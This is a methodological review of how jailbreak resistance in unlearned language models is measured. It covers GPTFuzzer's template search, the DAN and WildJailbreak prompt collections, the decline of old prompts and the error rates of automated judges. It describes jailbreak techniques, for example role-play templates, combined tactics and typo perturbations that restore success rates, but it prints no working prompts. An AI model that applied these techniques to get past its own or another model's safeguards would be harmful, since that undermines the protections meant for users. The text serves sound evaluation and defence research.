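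Some researchers run the search against the unlearned model, as an adaptive attack. Others use templates that the search found on other models, as a fixed test suite. Reusing templates takes little compute and gives every model the same test, and the transfer results show that it can be effective. But a low attack success rate may only mean that the templates exploit weaknesses that the unlearned model does not share.

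Replaying templates can also exaggerate the benefit of unlearning. Templates found by searching against the original model were selected because they work on that model, so almost any substantial change to it is likely to make some of them fail, even if a new search would quickly find replacements.

An ordinary update to ChatGPT in 2023 had a similar effect on the human-written templates. An average of 52 of the 77 templates worked on each question in the March version, compared with 22 in the June version. The success rates of seven templates fell by more than 90 percentage points. But every question still had at least one template that worked, and the best template's success rate fell only from 100% to 99%, so the update made almost no difference to an attacker who could choose the best template.

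A third group of papers uses only the list of harmful questions, without any fuzzing. Researchers test ordinary refusal when they send the questions without a template, or another attack when they combine the questions with it. The list mixes serious crimes, such as bank robbery, with petty cruelty, such as undermining someone's confidence. The phrase "the GPTFuzzer questions" can refer to different sets, because the question set changed between the 2023 and 2024 experiments.

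Running GPTFuzzer's search is easy to confuse with replaying its prompts, because its parts are easy to reuse separately. The project's GitHub page links to a downloadable copy of the judge model and supplies the labelled replies used to train it. The instructions for TurboFuzzLLM, a later Amazon fuzzer listed on Ecosyste.ms, begin with downloading GPTFuzzer's templates. Checking whether a paper gives a query budget for the unlearned model helps show which procedure it used, since a search needs a budget and a replay needs only a number of prompts.

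Even a search against the unlearned model may adapt very little. If no attempt has succeeded, every template has an average reward of zero, so the formula ranks the least-selected template highest. GPTFuzzer then cycles through the seeds, trying each of the 77 six or seven times in 500 queries. Against a highly resistant model, it is therefore close to a fixed suite with random rewording until an attempt succeeds.

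GPTFuzzer changes the template but never the question, so a defence that recognises keywords in the question could block every version. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that the new templates often resemble the old ones, which makes it hard to discover a new kind of attack. If the judge mistakes an unlearned model's gibberish for a harmful answer, GPTFuzzer will also keep that template and produce more like it, and the measured attack success rate will rise even though nobody has obtained any harmful information.

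### Budget, seeds and stopping rule

A larger budget can turn a small weakness into a high attack success rate. If each attempt on a question has an independent probability q of success, the probability of at least one success in B attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ᴮ

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q = 0.5%, the chance of at least one success is 39% after 100 attempts and 92% after 500. Real attempts are not independent, and a search that builds on its successes should do better than this. Even so, a success rate from a 500-query search is not comparable with one from a single attempt. When GPTFuzzer searches for templates that work across many questions, a larger query budget lets it test more candidates, so the success rate of the best template found can only stay the same or rise.

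The choice of seeds had an even clearer effect in the 2023 experiments. On the 46 questions that had resisted every human-written template, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave these results with a limit of 500 queries per question:

| Seeds | Questions with a success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Templates that had failed on every question | 21 of 46 | 359 |
| All 77 templates | 43 of 46 | 178 |
| Templates that had worked at least once | 45 of 46 | 106 |
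| Five best templates | 46 of 46 | 22 |

The attack success rate ranges from 46% to 100% for the same model, questions, judge and limit. However, the researchers sent the model 7,700 prompts to choose the five best seeds, and the average of 22 queries excludes those prompts. An attacker who didn't already know the best seeds would need more queries.

Some later fuzzers do not depend on seeds. Gong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PAPILLON*, describe one that starts without human-written templates, so the quality of a template collection no longer affects the result. Its attack success rates are not directly comparable with GPTFuzzer's, even on the same model. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakRadar*, argue that many other published comparisons are also unreliable because researchers have tended to study attacks in isolation, with mismatched settings or only a few competing methods.

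Whether to measure success per question or per query depends on when the search stops. A search that stops at the first success can succeed only once per question, even if many other prompts would also have worked. With all 77 seeds, GPTFuzzer succeeded on 93% of the 46 questions, but only about 0.5% of its queries were successful. The 0.5% shows how much work the attack required, but it is a poor measure of the danger because an attacker who wants one answer can ignore the failures.

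To measure the effect of unlearning, researchers should run a new search against both the original and the unlearned model, with the same seeds, query limit, stopping rule and judge. They should also report the number of queries used, because a high limit can hide progress. With a limit of 500 queries per question, both models will have an attack success rate of 100% even if the search needs 20 queries per question before unlearning and 400 afterwards.

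## Jailbreak prompts collected from the public internet

GPTFuzzer's search starts from templates that people posted online. Other researchers test models directly on such prompts, without a search. Collected prompts are appealing mainly because they are realistic: ordinary users wrote them, and anyone can copy them without technical skill. How well they measure jailbreak resistance depends on which prompts people chose to post and how developers have responded to them since.

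### The "Do Anything Now" collection

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presented a collection of prompts that many later papers reuse. The title comes from DAN, an early prompt that told ChatGPT to play a character without rules. The researchers gathered prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on three Reddit forums, six Discord servers and three prompt-sharing websites, and in two existing datasets. They found 15,140 prompts, including 1,405 jailbreaks. Of the 7,308 accounts that posted prompts, 803 posted at least one jailbreak.

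The labels came mostly from the platforms' users. For most sources, the researchers counted a prompt as a jailbreak if its poster had tagged or described it as one. On JailbreakChat, a website devoted to jailbreaks, they counted every prompt. Three people then labelled a random sample of 200 jailbreak prompts and 200 regular ones, and their agreement was almost perfect (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.925, where 1 is the maximum). This figure measures their agreement with each other, not with the users' tags.

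For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) wanted templates that work with any harmful question, to train a jailbreak detector. They kept about 900 of the 2,674 prompts that the released dataset labels as jailbreaks. They discarded 1,036 role-play scenarios from the website FlowGPT, mostly long stories meant to produce explicit content, with no place to insert a different question. They also discarded harmless prompts and harmful requests with no jailbreak attached. This filtering matters for the ASR too, because if a tester adds a question about bomb-making to a story written for another purpose and the model doesn't answer, that is weak evidence that the model is safe.

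The collection is a sample of what people chose to share. About 79% of the 803 accounts posted a jailbreak only once, which suggests that most were amateurs. On FlowGPT, which requires users to name the model a prompt is for, 90% of the jailbreak prompts targeted GPT-3.5. Shen and colleagues also found posts asking readers not to share one group of prompts on public platforms, and those prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit. A public collection therefore probably under-represents the prompts that attackers most want to keep private.

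### Success rates on the models of 2023

To choose prompts for testing, Shen and colleagues grouped the 1,405 prompts by similarity of wording, which gave 131 groups. Only 11 groups had nine or more members. From each of these they took the earliest prompt, the latest, the most typical and two at random, for a total of 55. GPT-4 wrote 30 questions for each of 13 uses that OpenAI's policy restricted, 390 in all, and the researchers checked that the questions were relevant. They asked each question five times with each prompt, so each model received 55 × 390 × 5 = 107,250 attempts. An attempt succeeded if the model answered the question rather than merely discussing the topic.

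| Model | Questions asked directly | Average of 55 jailbreak prompts | Best jailbreak prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
| ChatGLM | 59.7% | 68.1% | 97.3% |
| Dolly | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% |
| Vicuna | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |

The first column is high because the 13 uses include political lobbying and legal and financial advice, which the models often provided without any jailbreak. GPT-3.5 answered 96.7% of the lobbying questions when asked directly but only 89.6% when they came with a jailbreak prompt, partly because some prompts told it to play a character with no interest in campaign emails. On questions about fraud, however, the rate rose from 0.7% to 63.2%. The overall averages don't show this difference. An unlearning method need not suppress legal advice, so a researcher who uses these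 questions to test one should report the categories separately or omit some of them.

### WildTeaming and WildJailbreak

Collections of prompts copied from forums include only what people thought worth posting. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) describes WildTeaming, a method that collects jailbreak ideas from ordinary chatbot conversations, whose users had not been told to attack the model. The conversations come from two large public logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. The researchers first took single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged. They then sent the prompts to Tulu2-7B, a model with light safety training, and kept the roughly 16,850 that produced replies a classifier labeled harmful.

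The researchers read about 200 of the jailbreak prompts and defined 35 tactics, such as presenting the harmful request as a joke. GPT-4 then went through the whole set, separating the underlying request in each prompt from the tactics around it and naming new tactics where necessary. It found about 105,000 instances of these tactics, which the researchers grouped by similar definitions into about 5,700 clusters.

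In the second stage, a language model writes new prompts by rewriting plain harmful questions with randomly selected tactics. Two filters then discard results that are off topic or no longer harmful. The researchers used this process to build WildJailbreak, a dataset of about 262,000 prompts with replies. It contains four kinds of prompts: plain harmful questions, jailbreak versions of harmful questions, harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, and harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak.

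A language model wrote the jailbreak prompts in WildJailbreak by combining tactics that chatbot users had tried. Some of those tactics may never have appeared together in a real conversation, so the success rate on WildJailbreak is a poor estimate of how often real users would succeed. The rate is better understood as a measure of resistance to a wide range of known tactics.

That range is wider, at least in absolute terms, than in the Do Anything Now collection, where the same analysis found 510 clusters of tactics in 666 prompts. However, the chat logs supplied about 25 times as many prompts, and the average number of tactics per prompt was similar (6.3 in the logs and 6.6 in the older collection), so sample size may explain much of the difference. The filtering would also exclude the tactics in any prompt that only a more capable model could follow, because that prompt would fail on Tulu2-7B.

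WildTeaming can also be run as an attack, generating new prompts for a question until one works on the target model. This is a harder test than the fixed dataset. The test is harder still if the attack learns from the target's replies which tactics to combine. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that, on three open models, random combinations succeeded in 9% to 25% of attempts, while combinations learned from the target's replies succeeded in 45% to 57%.

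### Near-duplicates and popularity

Users who find a working jailbreak tend to copy it, change a few lines and post it again, so a collection can hold many versions of one idea. Suppose that 60 of the 100 templates in a suite are variants of DAN and all 100 work on a model. If the developer blocks only DAN, the ASR falls from 100% to 40%, but an attacker still has 40 working templates. Related prompts also make the rate less precise than the same number of unrelated prompts would. Shen and colleagues limit the problem by choosing five prompts from each large group, so a group with 40 members has no more influence than one with nine.

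The researchers' main test left out the small groups, which made up 91% of the total. On average, prompts in a small group came from only two accounts and circulated for 42 days, while those in a large group came from 24 accounts and circulated for 208 days. When the researchers tested 129 prompts from the small groups on GPT-3.5, the average success rate was still 64.4%, only slightly below the 68.5% for the large groups, and 16 of the prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time.

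Popularity also determines which jailbreaks developers see. JailbreakChat sorted its prompts by net votes, so the best-known jailbreaks were at the top of a public page. A test suite drawn from such a list consists largely of the attacks developers are most likely to have already blocked.

### How the prompts age

Shen and colleagues repeated their test on three versions of GPT-3.5 released in 2023.

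| Version | Questions asked directly | Prompts from large groups | Prompts from small groups | Best prompt, large groups | Best prompt, small groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 64.4% | 99.8% | 100% |
| June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 61.4% | 99.7% | 100% |
| November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 16.2% | 47.7% | 86.7% |

By November, asking a question directly worked four times as often, on average, as putting it in a popular jailbreak template. The success rate for direct questions had not changed, so the model was no more likely to refuse the questions themselves. Apparently, either the model had learned to recognise the templates or OpenAI had added a filter that did. When the researchers put harmless questions, such as a simple sum, into the templates that no longer worked, the model refused those too.

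The protection was also easy to weaken. Adding random typos to 5% of the words in the popular prompts raised their average success rate from 10.3% to 38.8%. Testing only the original prompts would therefore have overstated how much safer GPT-3.5 had become in five months.

An unlearned model could produce the same pattern if its training taught it to refuse anything resembling a jailbreak. A simple check is to test it on harmless questions in the same templates, and WildJailbreak includes many such prompts. If the model also refuses these, its low ASR is poor evidence of unlearning.

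More recent results confirm that old prompts have become much less effective, though they still work to some extent. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) compared several fixed suites on ten models, including newer and larger ones. Plain harmful questions succeeded 18.4% of the time, and adding DAN prompts from the Shen collection raised this only to 27.4%. WildJailbreak reached 63.2%, but it uses its own harmful questions, so part of the gap may come from those rather than from its tactics. The researchers also built a new suite by running recent attack methods on four small open models and keeping the prompts that worked on the most models. This suite succeeded up to 81.8% of the time on the ten models, none of which had been used to choose the prompts. A model can therefore look fairly safe on the 2023 prompts and still be easy to jailbreak with another fixed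 suite.

*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar decline when it repeated 11 published attacks on 12 Llama and GPT models. Attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models, especially within the same family. Some also succeeded much less often than their inventors had reported, partly because *JailMeter* used a stricter judge that required a complete answer to the original question. An attack's published success rate can therefore fall because the judging changed, even if the attack works as well as before.

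The largest recent test of known attacks suggests that their effect now depends heavily on the model. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models with 264 harmful requests, first plainly and then using 11 known jailbreak techniques. Overall, unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack. They rose by an average of about 21 percentage points in the three models with 31 billion parameters or fewer, but fell in three of the five larger models. The researchers suggest that these three larger models may be refusing prompts because they look like jailbreaks, as GPT-3.5 seems to have done in November 2023. Other possible causes they list are real robustness, failure to understand the altered prompts and errors in judging.

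People can still jailbreak models with old techniques. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) analyses a challenge in which participants tried to jailbreak a model in conversation. DAN-style prompts succeeded 31.8% of the time, the highest rate of any composite strategy once one unusually easy task was excluded. Some tasks involved getting the model to reveal a secret word or its hidden instructions, so the figure is not a rate of harmful answers. Participants could also adjust their wording as they went, which a fixed set of prompts doesn't allow.

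Whether a suite of jailbreak prompts is out of date depends on the model being tested. Hand-written templates usually worked on the Llama model before Safe Unlearning, so they were a meaningful test of it, even if the ideas behind them were old. If a model already resisted the templates before unlearning, a low attack success rate afterward would be little evidence that unlearning worked.

### When developers train on the test

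Publishing a suite also lets developers train on it. WildJailbreak was released mainly to help others train safer models. A model trained on the prompts paired with safe replies may do well on similar prompts without being much harder to attack in other ways. Researchers who start from a commercial or open-weight chat model often can't tell whether it was trained this way, because developers rarely publish their safety training data.

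Even a careful split between training and test prompts may leave the two closely related. In *Self-ReSET*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models on plain requests from WildJailbreak and another dataset, then tested them partly on WildJailbreak's jailbreak prompts. WildJailbreak's plain requests and jailbreak prompts came from the same project and cover the same categories of harm. They also used other tests, including the jailbreak prompts from the Safe Unlearning experiments, which makes their results more convincing than results from WildJailbreak alone would be.

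Training on old jailbreaks appears to help against later ones from the same communities. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of data and ran it on the following nine. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, which would be a serious problem for a company handling millions of requests, but it still caught about 94% of them. The dataset makes the task somewhat easy, since 3,000 of its roughly 3,900 jailbreaks were made by combining just 76 JailbreakChat templates with different harmful questions. Still, the result suggests that publicly shared jailbreaks change slowly, so training on older prompts of the same type may be enough for a developer to do well on a test suite collected from the internet, even without the exact test prompts.

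Maple and colleagues keep their attack prompts private and let approved auditors examine them. This prevents developers from training on the prompts, but other researchers can't easily check or reuse them. *Jailbreak Distillation* proposes regularly rebuilding the test suite with new attacks and models. That keeps the test difficult, but scores from different versions can't be compared unless someone retests the older models.

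### Why fuzzed and wild suites overlap

Researchers often report one ASR for GPTFuzzer templates and another for prompts collected online. Low rates on both are not independent confirmation of resistance, because the two sets of prompts have similar origins. GPTFuzzer starts from human-written jailbreaks like those Shen and colleagues collected, and the new versions it generates often stay close to the originals. AutoDAN, another automated attack, also starts from human-written jailbreaks.

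Newer datasets are often derived from earlier ones. Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) applied each of 912 strategies from WildJailbreak to 125 harmful questions from another dataset, producing 114,000 jailbreak prompts. Every strategy had already passed through WildTeaming's filters, and a model trained on WildJailbreak would have an advantage on all 114,000 prompts.

Two suites derived from common sources are more likely to miss the same weakness. Suppose each has a 30% chance of missing a particular weakness. Both would miss it 9% of the time if the suites were independent, but this could rise to nearly 30% if they rely on the same few ideas. Both types of suite also usually leave out attacks spread over several messages.

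GPTFuzzer changes the wording, so a model that has only learned to recognise well-known templates should do worse on the fuzzed versions, much as GPT-3.5 did when Shen and colleagues added typos. If attack success rates are low on both suites, and both suites worked well on the original model, the defence probably doesn't depend on exact wording. It may still depend on recognising role-play or some other feature common to both suites.

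A large difference between the attack success rates on wild and fuzzed prompts can be informative if the harmful questions, judge and number of attempts are the same. A low rate on the wild prompts and a high rate on the fuzzed ones suggests that the model recognises familiar text. The opposite result suggests that the wild collection contains a tactic missing from GPTFuzzer's starting templates, and the researcher can look for it by checking which prompts succeeded.

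## Deciding whether a reply counts as a successful attack

To calculate an attack success rate, a person or a program has to classify every reply. Many replies are easy to classify, since a plain refusal is a failure and complete bomb-making instructions are a success. Yu and colleagues defined two harder cases, which fall between these, while labelling data for GPTFuzzer. In a partial refusal, which they counted as a failure, the model plays the role the template asks for, such as a criminal hacker, but withholds the forbidden information. In partial compliance, the model gives the information and adds a warning. They counted this as a success because the reply still contains the harmful content.

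People can apply such definitions, but they can't read every reply in a large test, and a fuzzer needs a verdict before it can choose its next template. Most researchers therefore use an automatic judge. Replies from unlearned models are harder to judge because some are neither refusals nor answers.

### Three kinds of judge

The simplest judge searches the reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. This takes little compute and always gives the same result for the same reply. But it can misjudge a reply that refuses in words not on the list, apologises and then answers anyway, or is irrelevant. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) found incoherent text among the replies that a phrase search counted as successful attacks.

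GPTFuzzer's judge is a trained classifier, a version of the small language model RoBERTa. Yu and colleagues labelled ChatGPT's 7,700 replies to the human-written templates by hand, trained the classifier on 80% of them and tested it on the rest. The test questions were new, but the templates and the model were the same, so the results don't show how well the classifier handles replies from other models. The classifier also takes at most 512 tokens of input, so it may miss harmful text late in a long reply.

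The HarmBench classifier is much larger. It is a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, fine-tuned to output yes or no. Zhang and colleagues used it to measure all the attack success rates in their unlearning experiments.

The third kind of judge is a general-purpose language model with written instructions, called a rubric. The best-known rubric is StrongREJECT, which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. The judge reads the harmful question and the reply, explains its reasoning, and then decides whether the model refused. It also rates how specific and how convincing the reply is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

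score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) ÷ 8

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, s is the specificity rating and c is the convincingness rating. Subtracting 2 and dividing by 8 puts the score on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose a model answers a question about counterfeiting money by describing the main stages plausibly but with few details. The judge decides this is not a refusal and gives it 3 for specificity and 4 for convincingness. The score is (3 + 4 − 2) ÷ 8, or 0.625. A warning at the start would not change the score, because under the rubric the judge should ignore disclaimers except in creative writing. If the reply were meaningless, the judge should class it as a refusal, which makes the score 0.

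Researchers can average these scores or turn them into an attack success rate by choosing a threshold. Nguyen and colleagues count a score above 0.5 as a success, so the two ratings must add up to at least 7. The counterfeiting reply would count as a success, but not if the judge lowered either rating by one point. Under the rubric, the judge also chooses the higher rating when unsure, which favours the attack.

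The judge's ratings are text, and software has to extract them. UK Government BEIS's *StrongREJECT* describes an implementation that does this by matching a pattern in the judge's output, so the judge has to follow the required format.

### How well judges agree with people

Yu and colleagues compared five judges on 1,540 replies reserved for testing. The table gives each judge's sensitivity (the share of successful attacks it identified) and false-positive rate (the share of failed attacks it labeled successful).

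| Judge | Accuracy | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Time for all replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase search | 71.0% | 34.3% | 8.8% | Under 1 second |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 67.6% | 12.7% | 3.3% | 4 minutes |
| ChatGPT | 87.8% | 87.8% | 12.3% | 9 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 92.0% | 92.5% | 8.2% | 87 minutes |
| RoBERTa classifier | 96.2% | 94.1% | 2.7% | 37 seconds |

Accuracy makes the weaker judges look better than they are. The figures imply that about 35% of the replies were real successes, so a judge that called every reply a failure would have been about 65% accurate. The moderation tool was only slightly more accurate than that. According to Yu and colleagues, one problem is that harmful advice may contain no toxic words. For example, telling someone to assemble a skilled team and plan carefully is harmful only if the question was about committing a crime.

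RoBERTa outperformed GPT-4 partly because it had been trained on thousands of similar replies labelled by the same people, while GPT-4 had only written instructions. RoBERTa is also faster, which is a more general advantage because a fuzzer may need to classify tens of thousands of replies.

Souly and colleagues used a more varied test. They collected 1,361 replies from four models under 17 jailbreak methods, had five people rate each reply, and took the median. One of the models had no safety training, so the sample contained many harmful answers. All scores in this comparison run from 0 to 1.

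| Judge | Average bias | Average absolute error | Agreement on ranking of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase search | +0.48 | 0.58 | −0.39 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.16 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT rubric with GPT-4o-mini | +0.01 | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| Small classifier trained on StrongREJECT scores | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 |

The last column is a rank correlation, where 1 means the judge and the human raters ranked the jailbreak methods in the same order. Phrase search has a negative value, so methods that scored high under it tended to score low with the human raters.

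Souly and colleagues explain this by showing that jailbreaks good at preventing refusals also tend to make a model less capable. When they applied the same jailbreaks to the model without safety training, which would have answered anyway, the ones best at preventing refusals tended to produce worse answers. GPT-4o also did worse on ordinary multiple-choice questions when they applied those jailbreaks. A garbled reply from an unlearned model may therefore partly result from the jailbreak, so researchers need to check how the original model replies to the same prompt.

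The errors in the table are small partly because many replies were easy to score. Souly and colleagues' figures imply that people gave about three-quarters of the replies a score of zero. On the remaining replies, the average error was 0.20 for the rubric and 0.24 for the HarmBench classifier.

Phrase search missed two-thirds of the successes in Yu and colleagues' data, probably because many harmful answers came with an apology or warning. In Souly and colleagues' data it greatly overstated success, because many replies contained neither a refusal nor any useful information. No fixed adjustment would correct both errors. Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the judge can even change which attack looks strongest.

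More recent studies give less reason to trust even the better judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four of them, including the HarmBench classifier, on replies from four models under five kinds of attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, accuracy was often close to 50%. On replies to plain harmful questions, the HarmBench classifier was right as little as 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and reached 58% for a larger Gemma model. Changing the threshold would not have helped much, because the judges' scores barely separated harmful replies from harmless ones. On some questions, the judges agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer.

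These results are hard to reconcile with Souly and colleagues' findings, or with the accuracy of about 94.5% that Zhang and colleagues cite for the HarmBench classifier. Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers selected the replies. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labelled only replies that StrongREJECT's small classifier had flagged as harmful. This removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies harmful, or about 22% (the paper attaches the percentages to the wrong groups). The near-chance accuracy therefore applies to difficult replies and understates how often judges are right overall.

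False positives are still a serious problem, because an attack success rate is calculated from flagged replies. The share of flagged replies that are really harmful also depends on the attack. One attack in the study makes up to 10,000 attempts per question, so even a judge that rarely makes mistakes can produce many false successes.

The choice of language model also affects a judge's accuracy. *ATTCK-R* (2026) tested three model judges on 279 conversations labelled by two doctoral students in cybersecurity. GPT-OSS-20B had an F1 score of 86%, GPT-4o-mini 66% and Qwen-3-8B 62%. The F1 score combines the share of flagged conversations that were real violations with the share of real violations that were flagged. A validated rubric may therefore perform much worse with another model. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own judge, which combined the StrongREJECT instructions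 with a Qwen model that nobody had validated for the task.

Judges can also give too much weight to the tone of a reply. *MetaBreak* (2025) examined the trained judge from SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark, and found that it missed some successful GPTFuzzer attacks in which the model gave harmful content and then abruptly refused to continue. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which adding an apology to the start of a reply shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. Unlearning that also rewards refusal may produce more replies that mix harmful content with refusal, and a judge that missed them would make the unlearned model look safer than it is.

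### Meaningless replies from unlearned models

Zhang and colleagues mark Circuit Breaker's gibberish replies, such as repeated symbols and broken words, as safe. This is correct in that nobody could use them to hurt anyone, but a user who got such a reply to an innocent question would say the model was broken. The attack success rate does not measure this damage, whichever judge is used. The table shows the verdict each kind of judge should give if it works as intended.

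| Reply | Phrase search | HarmBench classifier | StrongREJECT rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Failure | Failure | 0 |
| Meaningless text | Success | Failure | 0, as a refusal |
| Coherent but harmless answer | Success | Failure | 0 or a low score |
| Harmful answer | Success | Success | Usually a high score |

Phrase search would make Circuit Breaker look like a failed defence, while the other judges would make it look much like a model that politely refuses. A better report would count four kinds of reply separately:

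- **Refusal:** the model declines and gives no harmful help, even if it stays in the role set by the template.
- **Nonsense:** the text has no coherent meaning or repeats itself endlessly.
- **Harmless answer:** the text is coherent but does not help with the harmful request. It may discuss the subject in general terms or simply translate the question.
- **Harmful answer:** some part of the reply helps with the request, even if the reply also contains a warning, a refusal or nonsense.

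Consider two unlearned models that each give 1,000 replies to the same jailbreak prompts:

| Model | Refusals | Nonsense | Harmless answers | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 950 | 5 | 25 | 20 |
| B | 300 | 640 | 40 | 20 |

A perfect classifier gives both models an attack success rate of 2%. A phrase search that recognised every refusal would give 5% for A and 70% for B. Only the four counts show that A mostly refuses and B mostly breaks down. A's result could come from refusal training alone, while B's suggests that unlearning has disrupted how the model processes these prompts. The original model's counts are also needed, because the prompts may already have produced nonsense before unlearning.

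Some of this sorting can be automated. Random strings of words usually have high perplexity under a separate, ordinary language model, so high perplexity is a useful warning sign. A reply that repeats one word hundreds of times has low perplexity because each repetition is easy to predict, so the software also needs to check for repetition. A person should then read a sample from each group.

False answers are harder to classify. A model that has lost the relevant facts but is still willing to help may produce instructions that are detailed, fluent and wrong. StrongREJECT may give such a reply a high score because it rates how convincing the reply is without checking it against a reliable source. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* were assessing compliance, so they could count malicious code as harmful even if it would not run. That standard makes sense for measuring whether a model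 is willing to help, but in a test of whether unlearning removed knowledge, it could count a wrong answer as a failure of unlearning when the errors are evidence that it worked.

Someone who knows the subject should check the facts in a sample of the harmful answers and report how many were substantially correct. This is easier with StrongREJECT's questions, which Souly and colleagues chose so that a person with internet access could write a good answer within an hour. Checking is much harder for questions about advanced biology or chemistry, because few people are qualified and the answers may be too dangerous to share.

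### How judge errors set a floor

When real successes are rare, a judge's mistakes can account for most of the measured rate. Nguyen and colleagues give the relationship as

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Here the true rate is the share of replies that careful human labelling would count as successes. Solving for it gives

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

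If a judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and it reports an attack success rate of 6.5%, the true rate is (0.065 − 0.05) ÷ (0.95 − 0.05), or about 1.7%. In a test of 1,000 replies, about 17 would be real successes, and the judge would detect about 16 of them. It would also flag about 49 of the 983 failed attacks, so about three-quarters of its reported successes would be false positives. A model that never gave a harmful answer would still have an observed rate of about 5%.

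The correction is only as accurate as the estimated error rates. The next table varies the false-positive rate while holding the observed rate at 6.5% and the sensitivity at 95%.

| False-positive rate | Corrected attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 3% | 3.8% |
| 4% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 1.7% |
| 6% | 0.6% |
| 7% | Below zero |

A success rate cannot be negative, so a negative result means that at least one of the estimates is wrong for this set of replies, or that chance has affected the figures. Small validation sets make this likely. If a judge wrongly flags 5 of 100 harmless replies, its real false-positive rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%, which is far too wide a range to correct an observed rate of 6.5%.

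*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction. It multiplies the attack success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are really harmful. In the example, precision is 16 ÷ 65, or about 25%, and the corrected rate is about 1.6%. This removes the false successes but does not add the real ones the judge missed.

A single margin of error can also be misleading. *ATTCK-R* estimates that its judge has a false-positive rate of about 12% and misses about 15% of violations, and it converts these figures into a margin of about ±2.5 percentage points. Under Nguyen and colleagues' formula, the error stays within that margin only if the true rate is between about 35% and 54%, where the two kinds of mistake largely cancel out. If the true rate were zero, the measured rate would be about 12%. A judge that is adequate for measuring an undefended model could therefore be nearly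 useless for measuring a successful defence.

Repeated attempts make false positives more damaging. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly flags 1% of failed replies and its mistakes are independent, it will report at least one success for about 39.5% of questions after 50 failed attempts at each. Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent, since a judge that misreads one meaningless reply may well misread others like it. Some questions may therefore produce many false successes and others none. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies per question instead of stopping at the first.

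A very low observed rate, however, limits how many false positives there can be. After Safe Unlearning, the Llama model's rate was 0.8%, so the HarmBench classifier flagged about 8 of 1,000 replies to hand-written templates. Even if all 8 were mistakes, its false-positive rate on these replies was no more than about 0.8%, so the 5% floor in the example didn't apply.

For a result like this, missed successes are the greater concern. If the classifier found only half of the harmful answers, the true rate could be as high as 1.6%, still far below the original 67.8%. A person could easily read all 8 flagged replies and a random sample of the others. Finding no harmful answers in a sample of 300 would suggest that fewer than about 1% of the unflagged replies are harmful.

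### Why error rates may not carry over

Researchers usually measure a judge's errors on ordinary models and then apply the judge to unlearned ones, even though the two kinds of model often fail and succeed in different ways.

A judge's false-positive rate depends on the mix of replies that failed attacks produce. Suppose a judge wrongly counts 1% of refusals and 10% of nonsense replies as successful attacks. If failed attacks on the original model produce only refusals, its false-positive rate is 1%. If failed attacks on the unlearned model produce half refusals and half nonsense, its false-positive rate is 5.5%. The unlearned model would then have an observed attack success rate of 5.5% even if it gave no harmful answers, and a correction based on the original model's 1% would remove less than a fifth of that error.

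It is unclear whether real judges have this much trouble with nonsense. Zhang and colleagues' low attack success rates for Circuit Breaker suggest that the HarmBench classifier usually labels nonsense as safe. *A Coin Flip for Safety* warns that Circuit Breaker's output may make judges less reliable, but it does not test any model trained with that method.

A judge's sensitivity can change too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges' accuracy varied between kinds of harm, so a judge that reliably recognises step-by-step instructions may miss more of the persuasive writing that often got past Safe Unlearning. An unlearned model may also give broken or incomplete answers that contain some useful information, and these are harder to judge than an undefended model's fluent answers.

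If the judge becomes less sensitive after unlearning, the measured attack success rate can fall even when the model gives harmful replies just as often. Suppose that 20% of replies are harmful both before and after unlearning, but the judge detects 95% of them before and only 60% afterward because the later replies are less fluent. If there are no false positives, the measured rate falls from 19% to 12%.

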